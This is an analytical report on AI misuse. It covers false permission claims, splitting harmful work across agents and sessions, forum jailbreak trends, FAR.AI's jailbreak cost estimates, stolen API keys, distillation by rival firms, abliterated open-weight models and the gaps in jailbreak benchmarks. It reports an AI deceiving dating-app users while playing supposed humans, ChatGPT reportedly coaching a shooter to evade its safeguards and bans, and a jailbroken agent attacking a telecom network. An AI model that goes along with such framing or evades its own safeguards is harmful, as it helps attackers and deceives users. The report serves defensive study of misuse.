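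Developers can't simply have their models reject every claim of permission, because many such claims are true. Talos also found the files of an apparently honest bug hunter, who had listed the computers he was and wasn't allowed to test and the payment for each class of flaw. The model helped him document more than 40 findings. A criminal could write a file that looks the same, and a model that sees only the conversation can't tell the two files apart.

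Stricter refusals also stop people who are telling the truth. While the AI company Hugging Face was dealing with a break-in in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, according to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*. A safeguard that reacts to how a request looks can block a defender because evidence from a real attack looks alarming, yet still help a criminal who describes his own attack in bland language.

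### Hiding the purpose and dividing the work

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The most thorough example in the Talos report is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks autonomously. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles, gave them instructions in neutral language, and told none of them the whole objective. The operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

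A weapons group in northern Yemen did something similar by hand. According to Anthropic, it was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise a vehicle in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

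Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. They concealed the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed it. Much of flight control is the same for a missile as for a civilian drone, and the group built on an open-source autopilot, so the individual requests may have looked like ordinary engineering.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. The company found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

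It's hard to say how much the group gained, because Anthropic says the actors in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and the expertise to use it, and the company saw only part of the Yemeni programme. The case is better evidence of how the group worked. It was willing to persist for months, had real engineering knowledge and had a reason to return after every refusal. A test in which the adversary sends one openly forbidden request, or even ten, assumes a much weaker adversary.

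In another case from the same report, an actor was building spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the actor broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Sometimes a single part of an operation doesn't reveal its purpose, so the operator doesn't need to disguise it. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of supposedly real people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed that customers believed they were paying to talk to humans. In a few of the conversations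 Anthropic sampled, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

In its discussion of biological misuse, Anthropic says that openly stated malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor. If this is also true of other kinds of misuse, safeguards that look for bad intentions in a single message will mostly catch the less capable misusers. Checks on the whole account have a better chance of catching the more capable ones, though in Yemen they took effect only after the group had got much of what it wanted.

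### Attackers with ordinary questions

Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces sergeant, had less to hide from ChatGPT. On 1 January 2025, he blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven bystanders. He shot himself an instant before the explosion. Five days before the attack, he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions.

The Colorado man who blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas asked ChatGPT about the legal limit on buying Tannerite, a brand of exploding rifle target, in Colorado, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police: Cybertruck driver used ChatGPT* (2025). CPR's *Colorado man who blew up Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used AI* (2025) reports that he also asked about the largest gun store in Denver. The sheriff said the man also looked into where to buy fireworks, how much explosive he would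 need, and how to get a phone without giving his identity, as CBS News reported in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, didn't think the questions could have raised any flags. That seems right for most of them individually, since plenty of people in Denver want to find a gun store, but it is less clear for all of them together. Someone who asks about quantities of explosive and an untraceable phone on the same day looks more suspicious than someone who asks about only one of these things, and a check on the whole conversation would have had more evidence than a check on each question alone.

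The adversary in a jailbreak test starts with a request the model should refuse. Most of Livelsberger's requests weren't like that, so a model could do very well on such a test and still answer nearly everything he asked. The model probably didn't help him much, because he was a trained soldier and could have used a search engine. The explosion doesn't show how much it helped, because although the blast was weaker than it could have been, investigators couldn't tell whether the device had failed or he had held back.

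The teenager who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 may have encountered safeguards more directly. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays a *Mother Jones* account that ChatGPT itself advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. ChatGPT also gave tips on avoiding another account ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

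*Mother Jones* didn't describe its sources, so these details need confirmation. The ChatGPT conversations may confirm them, since OpenAI lost a bid to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). If the account is accurate, a lone attacker needed no outside expertise to look for ways around both refusals and bans.

### What criminals tell each other

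The Cambridge forum study's findings are less alarming. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

Two researchers analysed 3,202 of these closely. They drew 300 at random from across the forums and the period, and another 300 from across the topics identified by a statistical model. A language model picked the remaining 2,600 or so because they seemed to be about "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from a description in plain language). About four in five of its picks were relevant, but its finer labels for them were nearly always wrong. The picks also made vibe coding look much more common than it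 was, which the random samples corrected. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Forum members were very interested in "Dark AI" chatbots, which sellers advertised as free of safeguards and sometimes as specially trained for crime. But members rarely reported getting anything useful from these chatbots. The apparent makers of one such product eventually conceded that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on a freely available model, and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

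Members had some early success jailbreaking ChatGPT, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days to a week. Many found the Chinese model DeepSeek less strict than its American rivals. Others moved to open-weight models that they could run on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the model. Those models were slower and generally much worse, and they needed expensive hardware.

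Beginners gained little from AI models. Forum members who could already program found chatbots useful for routine code, much as they had once used search engines and cheat sheets. Beginners couldn't tell which part of the code had broken, or explain the fault to the model well enough to get it fixed. They also had less need of AI-written code, because the forums are full of ready-made attack scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw. AI made more difference in spam, fake websites and romance scams, where criminals already relied on automation and the text they needed was often innocent enough for a model to write without a jailbreak.

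Part of this is an argument from silence. The researchers reason that if AI had greatly helped beginners, forum members would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they do with every other useful method. They admit that the most successful users might not post. Still, members compete for status and customers, so it would be odd if none had boasted of a repeatable success.

Hughes and colleagues then added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. The biggest change was that many forum members had started using Claude for coding, just as legitimate programmers had. The members used it mostly to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get good results, and people who had finished a project often couldn't make money from it. More sellers were offering fake access to Claude.

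Jailbreaks had become more elaborate by then. One member's method required models from two companies and a connection to a reverse-engineering tool. The researchers take this as a sign that developers' countermeasures were working fairly well. The newer sample is weaker evidence about the forums as a whole, though, because a language model picked 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had seen in the earlier round that such a selection can mislead.

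### Weak safeguards or a real obstacle?

Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, while Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that they hinder large-scale misuse by beginners. The two studies looked at different things:

| | Cisco Talos | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Users of AI tools who exposed their logs by accident | Members of open forums who chose to post |
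| Models | Mostly closed models, with some uncensored ones | Mainstream chatbots, "Dark AI" and open-weight models |
| Tasks | Hacking and fraud, often passed off as legitimate work | Finding jailbreaks to share; fraud, spam and general coding |
| Dates | Published August 2026; at least some logs from that year | November 2022 to July 2026 |
| Question about safeguards | Did the model do the work in the end? | Did safeguards slow the spread of misuse? |

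Differences in timing explain little of the disagreement. Forum members were still struggling with jailbreaks in the first half of 2026, while at least some of the people in the Talos logs were getting what they wanted. There is also little sign that models became impossible to persuade later in the year. In November, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators, testing the models by posing as ordinary users, had got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

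The choice of models probably matters more. Talos includes people who switched to an uncensored model and completed their task. Their success counts against safeguards in general but is not evidence about the model that refused. Forum members who also switched often complained about the quality of the output, so for them the safeguard had partly worked by pushing them to a worse tool.

The studies would disagree somewhat even if safeguards were equally strong for everyone, because they found their people in different ways. People ask a forum for a jailbreak when they don't have one that works, so forum posts overrepresent failures. Talos's logs overrepresent successes, because people build up long logs when a model keeps working for them.

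The tasks differ too. Forum members wanted jailbreaks that anyone could copy, and ideally a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain. When such a prompt circulates, the developer can find and block it, which may be why it lasts only days. The bulk emailer's lie about his old customers was useless to anyone else, but it gave the developer no standard phrase to block. Some forum members had also seen the advantage of not relying on a standard prompt. One described jailbreaking as social engineering, the hacker's term for manipulating people, and advised others to approach a forbidden subject gradually.

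Both studies can therefore be right. Safeguards seem to be fairly good at stopping tricks that spread from person to person, and poor at stopping a patient individual with a believable reason for asking. Hughes and colleagues say that safeguards can't deter a motivated attacker, but that they add friction, the extra effort that keeps misuse from growing into an industry. The DDoS operator in the Talos logs met this friction, having to argue with the model again for every repair to the tool.

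The forum study may overstate how well safeguards work. Beginners also had ready-made scripts and lacked the skill to use AI well, and either could explain why they gained so little from it. The complaints about short-lived jailbreaks are better evidence because they concern the safeguards directly. The researchers also cite a seller who offered AI-made nude pictures of real women in 2023, and infer that most people couldn't easily make such pictures. But the seller charged a dollar each, so once one person could make the pictures, others could buy them cheaply.

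The evidence on skill is also puzzling. Talos and the forum study both conclude that skill largely determines what people achieve with AI. Yet among Anthropic's 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between people's technical skill, as graded by Claude, and the rest of a risk score. The rest of the score covered such things as intent, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

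However, a clumsy attacker with a dangerous plan can score high without harming anyone, because that score doesn't measure success. The sample also leaves out people who achieved too little to leave a detailed record. They are probably the least skilled, so the link between skill and results may well be stronger among everyone who tries than in the sample. For now, the evidence that unskilled people can obtain harmful material from a model is much stronger than the evidence that they can do much with it.

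## What does it cost an attacker to get a capable and compliant model?

An attacker who wants help from AI needs a model that can do the task and won't refuse it. In July 2026, testers failed to find a reliable jailbreak for two of the leading models, but they found reliable ones for two rival models at an average cost of less than $300 each. Attackers can also use someone else's account, or run an open-weight model that nobody supervises. The strength of one company's safeguards therefore matters less than it might seem, unless the attacker needs something that only that company's model can do.

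### When an attack is worth making

Threat models in security often assume an attacker who keeps trying until something works. According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, this can't be true for every user of the internet, because there were two billion users and nowhere near two billion attackers. Someone who attacks for money stops when the money isn't worth the trouble. In symbols, an attack is worth making only if

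pG > C + R

G is what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds, and p is the chance that it does. C is the cost, including the attacker's time. R is the expected loss from discovery, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by what the attacker would lose. The article compares only an average gain with a cost, but separating the risk makes it easier to compare routes that differ mainly in how likely they are to expose the attacker.

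C has to include the work of finding victims and of turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. A stolen bank password is worth little because banks reverse fraudulent transfers. The thief needs a "money mule", who receives the money and sends it on by a method the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Even large operations can earn little. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made $2.7 million.

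A one-time cost matters less if the attacker can spread it over many attacks. If a jailbreak costs F to find and works for n attacks before the developer blocks it, it costs F/n per attack. A $300 jailbreak costs 30 cents per attack if it lasts for 1,000 attacks, but $30 if it lasts for ten. A developer can therefore raise the attacker's cost per attack by blocking jailbreaks sooner, even if new ones are just as easy to find.

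AI can also make unprofitable attacks profitable. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a scam that takes hours of conversation, and the scammer must succeed once in 20 attempts to cover the cost of his time. To choose his targets, he needs a sign that is 500 times as common among people who would fall for the scam as among other people, and he will rarely find one. If a model does the talking so cheaply that one success in 2,000 is enough, the sign needs to be only five times as common. This may be partly why AI appeals to romance scammers.

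Attackers also avoid work that they don't need to do. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied "mass attackers", who break into large numbers of computers through known software flaws. In their model, the number of computers that an attacker can still break into after time t is

N(t) = Nθe^(−λt)

N is the total number of computers, θ is the share that have the flaw, and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, costs a lot up front. So the attacker keeps using the old exploit while its income shrinks, and pays for a new one only when he expects the extra income to cover that cost.

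Allodi and colleagues tested this on about two million records of attacks that the security company Symantec had detected. Attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. When two attacks on a computer came 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The one clear exception was a version of Internet Explorer in which attackers used two flaws, but the second exploit was almost a copy of the first, so it took almost no effort to write.

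The theory's variables account for only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks hit. Allodi and colleagues also accept that the pattern might instead exist because only a few people can write exploits and they are busy. The theory isn't meant for the small number of groups that choose a valuable target and prepare an attack specially for it.

If people who misuse AI behave like mass attackers, they will choose the cheapest model that is good enough and keep using it until it stops working. Their main options are to break a well-guarded model, move to a less guarded one, use stolen or resold access, or run an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

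### The price of a jailbreak

The best price estimates for the first two routes come from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, including role play, claims of authority and ways of encoding text. They adapted most of these from research papers, public code and online communities. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

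The researchers tried these jailbreaks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They tested each jailbreak on 8 requests per area, then tested the more successful ones on 24 more, and finally tested those that remained on the full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail.

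| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The cost also depends on what the attacker wants help with. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although ten of the expert's jailbreaks had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

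The $58 is the average amount that FAR.AI spent for each working jailbreak it found for Grok. It found 63, which implies a total of about $3,650, or $3.65 for each jailbreak it tried. About one in 16 worked. For Gemini, it spent about $5,000, and about one in 56 worked.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and wants to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a thrifty attacker would spend before finding the first one in a particular area. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

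cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × D

The attacker tries each jailbreak on 8 requests and, if it works on at least half of them, on 95 more. The 103 requests are enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a modest chance of error. The average price of a request is c, and s is the average chance that a jailbreak passes the first test, so the bracket gives the average number of requests per jailbreak. There are n jailbreaks in the pool, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so the attacker has to try roughly n/W of them. D is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different and rises if they are variations on one idea, because the attacker is then looking for a single weakness instead of many.

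By this method, the cost for Grok ranged from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, leaving out biology, and the cost for Gemini from $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay much more, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, but the prices depend on how well the attacker plans the search.

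The $14,200 is a statistical floor. If no jailbreak works, W is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous cost. Timm and colleagues replaced W with 3, because when something never happens in n tries, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. The floor is the same for every model and area where no jailbreak worked, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break. It also applies only to jailbreaks built from the same techniques in the same way. An attacker with a new technique might pay less than $14,200, or might never succeed.

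The formula counts only the fees for using the models. Timm and colleagues say that it assumes an attacker who already has their tools, and that for anyone else it is useful for comparing models but isn't an actual price. It leaves out the time people spent collecting the techniques, writing the program and building the graders, just as the query counts in the phishing contest leave out human time. This omission matters most for the expert's jailbreaks, 77% of which worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Someone with the same skill would usually need only one or two tries, so the fees would be tiny compared with the value of the expert's time.

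The figure also does not include the cost of account bans. A real attacker who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents may lose the account, and perhaps the next one too. Bans would make the true cost higher, especially at a company that watches for repeated attempts.

Other omissions make the figure too high. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can work better against the best-guarded models. Their graders also missed about 24% of the successful answers in a human-checked sample. Many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak, either. Someone with one question can stop after getting an answer, and many of the hackers in the Cisco logs only had to say that they had permission.

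FAR.AI's results are therefore good evidence that some models were much easier to break than others in July 2026, but weaker evidence of what any particular attacker would have paid. It's also uncertain how useful the answers would have been, because the researchers checked whether they were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

### Stolen keys and resellers

An attacker who steals access doesn't pay the fees in FAR.AI's estimate. Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, a long password, and the provider charges each request to the key owner's account. According to Anthropic, an attacker with a stolen key can sell it, use computing power at the owner's expense, and avoid being identified, because the activity appears to come from the owner.

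An API key is in some ways more useful to a thief than a bank password. The thief doesn't need a money mule, because he can use the computing directly, and nobody can reverse a request that the model has already answered. He can also sell the key to a broker. Brokers supply fraudulent resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key when it stops working.

Many owners expose their keys by accident, in public code, websites or phone apps. One French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for keys and passwords. Other thieves set up websites offering discounted access to AI models and persuaded visitors to install fake versions of tools such as Claude Code. The fake tools kept stealing new credentials after victims replaced the old ones.

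Thieves also target services that hold keys for many users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who regularly take keys from One API and New API, two platforms popular in countries that censor the internet. Some attackers just try the default password. Google calls the resulting black market "thriving", but neither company gives a typical price for a key.

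Stolen keys can last long enough to be useful. In spring 2026, a lone hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. He switched among several so that his requests mixed with those of their owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used another victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. A developer who bans accounts one at a time has a difficult choice in such cases because each account belongs to a real customer.

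Attackers partly automate the search for unprotected models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that Symantec set up to look like an AI service without a password. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for files that might contain more keys. One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an AI agent, which was supposed to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

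Those instructions also included a jailbreak, in which the hijackers told the model that reading secret files was ordinary development work and that refusing would be a betrayal. An attacker with a stolen key avoids paying and can often get around a ban, but the model can still refuse. Stolen access therefore often supplements the first two routes rather than replacing them. It also weakens safeguards that depend on an account's history, because that history belongs to someone else.

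Buyers also can't be sure what they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Claude credentials and sold them to other resellers. The sellers of a criminal product called Xanthorox described it as a custom AI that ran on their own computers, but Google found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and use companies' models instead.

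Even a skilled attacker may be unable to get access to the most closely guarded models. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then used similar methods on about thirty other AI companies in four days. He tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic says they all failed, though he did get keys to models already on sale.

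### Rivals who copy models

Some companies have much more to gain from a model than a criminal does. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Developers often do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but they generally forbid competitors from distilling them. A rival who succeeds saves part of the cost of developing a model, so G in the inequality is very large. The main penalty is losing some accounts.

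Anthropic reports campaigns by several Chinese companies that used false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys to get access:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
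| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all five companies. They also cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies by effort. But even the smallest campaign was far larger than most academic attacks. Google's largest example from late 2025 involved just over 100,000 prompts. Google says it noticed the campaign as it happened and protected the model's reasoning.

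The copiers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides or summarises to make copying harder. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting it. Most failed, but the company then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Assuming unlimited tries was unrealistic for spammers, but it seems about right for a large company with thousands of accounts.

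Bans did little to stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its requests to a second group of accounts after Anthropic closed the first group of nearly 5,000. A person who is banned loses their account history and perhaps the use of their phone number, but a company that buys accounts in bulk can treat bans as a business expense. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and requires some users to prove their identity.

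Anthropic's safeguards on Fable led Zhipu to switch models but did not end its campaign. The company had made hacking puzzles from public data on software flaws and wanted a leading American model to solve them, so that it could train its own model on the solutions. It first tried Fable, but gave up on it because the safeguards against cyber misuse spoiled the results. Its employees then moved to another American company's best model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, specifically because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

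Other attackers can also use a copied model later. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models, and FAR.AI lists Qwen3.5 among the open-weight models it used. In Anthropic's experiments, copying a frontier model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. The copy doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this danger, and it doesn't say how much of any Qwen model's ability came from Claude.

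### Models with their refusals removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They couldn't test hundreds of thousands of models one by one, so they trained a program to predict which were uncensored, based on each model's description, its training data and the models it came from. The program flagged 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

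Some developers retrained a model on harmful material, or on conversations from which they had deleted every refusal. Others used abliteration, which finds the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it without retraining. In the researchers' tests, retraining raised the share of harmful prompts that models answered from about 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from about 13% to 68%. Ready-made scripts were available, so the work required little skill.

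A criminal has fewer distinct models to choose from than the total of 11,598 suggests, because 8,647 of them were compressed copies. Download counts are also a poor measure of criminal use. The most downloaded model, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its makers had released without safeguards. Most people presumably downloaded it for ordinary reasons.

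Lin and colleagues also looked for products that used these models. They found 52 websites, of which 37 offered sexual role play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. On three criminal forums they found only 32 relevant posts, of which 20 advertised products and the rest taught others how to run a model themselves. Uncensored models had users, but in 2025 there was much more evidence of sexual content than of cybercrime.

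With this route, the download is free, nobody can ban the attacker, and no company sees what he types. The main weakness has been the quality of the models. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues name were mostly small and are now old, which fits the complaints on the criminal forums. But the best open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of its harmful test requests, and used other open-weight models to rate them because commercial ones often refused. So safety researchers, who had good reason to want good results, found open-weight models good enough for part of their work.

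A criminal used such a model to attack a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company Malbear Labs found the attacker's files on an unprotected server. The files included more than 70 transcripts from an AI agent that ran on DeepSeek Flash and had carried out the attacks over more than two weeks.

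The operator only chose a range of computers to attack, put three of them off limits, and sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". The agent got in through a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in August, then used two more flaws, from 2020 and 2013. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. This roughly fits the theory of the work-averse attacker, since old flaws and a cheap model were enough.

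The operator used a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction; he hadn't changed the model's weights to remove its refusals. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. Mascellino doesn't say whether the operator ran the model on his own computers or paid for a hosted service, so the case could belong to the second route or the fourth. Either way, he didn't need to break one of the best-guarded models.

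The damage is less certain than the method. The transcripts showed the agent collecting passwords, private keys and a healthcare organisation's user data. The agent also reported reaching a database with millions of patient records. *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) centres on this claim, but an agent's report of its own success isn't strong evidence. It's unclear from Malbear's post whether anyone checked the claim with the victims, or whether all 13 organisations suffered a breach.

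*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another Chinese-speaking attacker also used DeepSeek's models, against organisations in Asia. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine work and write malware. AI may not have caused all of that increase, and Chinese hackers might choose a Chinese model as much for convenience as for its weak safeguards. Still, these cases make it hard to argue that an attacker needs the best American model.

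### When hardening one model changes the outcome

The four routes have different weaknesses:

| Route | Price | Skill | Reliability | Risk to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a well-guarded model | Over $14,200 by FAR.AI's method, if possible at all | High | Low, because the developer can block a jailbreak it discovers | The developer can see the prompts and ban the account |
| Use a less guarded commercial model | About $58 to $278 in fees, plus labour | Moderate, or just a plausible story | Good until the developer improves the safeguards | Much the same, if the developer is watching |
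| Steal or buy access | Usually below the official price | Low to buy, higher to steal | Poor, because keys stop working, sellers cheat and models can still refuse | Bans fall on the key's owner, but a seller may rob the buyer |
| Run an altered open-weight model | Free download, plus hardware | Low to moderate | Few refusals, but often weaker answers | No AI company sees the prompts |

An invented example shows when better safeguards on one model would help. Suppose an attacker expects to gain $10,000 from a successful crime and can choose among three models. Model A is the most capable, model B is a less guarded rival, and model C is open-weight. A compliant version costs $500 for A, $800 for B and $1,000 for C, including labour and risk.

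The attacker is considering two crimes. The first is a fraud that needs well-written messages, which all three models can produce. The second is a break-in that requires finding a new software flaw, which only model A does well. The table gives his chance of success and his expected profit, which is that chance multiplied by $10,000, minus the cost.

| Model | Cost and risk | Fraud: chance of success | Fraud: expected profit | Break-in: chance of success | Break-in: expected profit |
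|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 20% | $1,500 | 20% | $1,500 |
| B | $800 | 18% | $1,000 | 3% | −$500 |
| C | $1,000 | 15% | $500 | 1% | −$900 |

At first he uses model A for both crimes. Then its developer improves the safeguards, and the cost of getting past them rises to $15,000. He would now lose $13,000 on either crime if he used model A.

For the fraud, the attacker moves to model B and still expects to make $1,000. The developer of A has cut his expected profit by a third, but his chance of success has fallen only from 20% to 18%. If the developer of B does the same, he can move to model C and will probably still commit the fraud. The potential victims are hardly any safer, even though each developer can truthfully report that its own model is now much harder to misuse.

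Both of the other models would lose him money on the break-in, so he gives up unless he knows a way to do it without AI. If he gives up, the same improvement to the same model has prevented this crime.

The result also depends on how much the attacker has to gain. If the break-in were worth $1 million to a government, a 20% chance of success would be worth $200,000, far more than the $15,000 needed to get past model A's safeguards. The protection also ends if other models catch up. At a cost of $1,000, model C becomes worth using for the original $10,000 break-in once its chance of success passes 10%, regardless of what model A's developer does.

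## Do jailbreak tests measure what a determined misuser could achieve?

Most jailbreak tests measure only how often a model gives a forbidden answer to a single, openly harmful request. A determined misuser can also split the task up, argue with a refusal, or come back the next day with a better idea. But he faces difficulties that most tests leave out, since the company may ban him and the answer he gets may be wrong. So while a bad score is a real warning, a good score is weak evidence that the model would withstand someone patient.

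### The misuser in a standard benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly typical test, released in October 2026 by MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The researchers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. They sent the requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then disguised with twelve known kinds of jailbreak, such as role play. They dropped one of the twelve from the results because of a grading problem. The attacker in this test sends one text message and can't answer a refusal, give the model tools, or see inside it, although anyone could download these models and do all three.

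The main result is the "resilience gap":

RG = NVR(plain) − NVR(attack)

NVR is the share of replies that don't break the benchmark's safety rules. Overall, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight models counted equally, the average gap for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones.

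Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. The models may be robust, they may not have understood the disguised requests, or the graders may have made mistakes. A model may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Whatever the reason, a misuser would drop a disguise that works worse than asking plainly and pick the best jailbreak for his purpose. The 18.65% figure is an average over all eleven jailbreaks, which is useful for comparing models but understates what one sensible attacker could get.

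Openly harmful requests represent clumsy misusers fairly well, but not more capable ones such as the Yemeni weapons group, whose requests often looked like ordinary engineering. Testing one model at a time makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether its own safeguards work, but it understates what a misuser can do, since he can take a refused request to another company. Allowing only one message also understates this. Many of the hackers in the Cisco logs got help only after answering the model's objections.

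Jailbreak tests assume too strong an attacker because they don't ban testers. A tester can send thousands of forbidden requests and start each one with a clean record. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and improved its safeguards' use of context from other conversations. A test in which every request seems to come from a new customer doesn't measure the effect of either protection.

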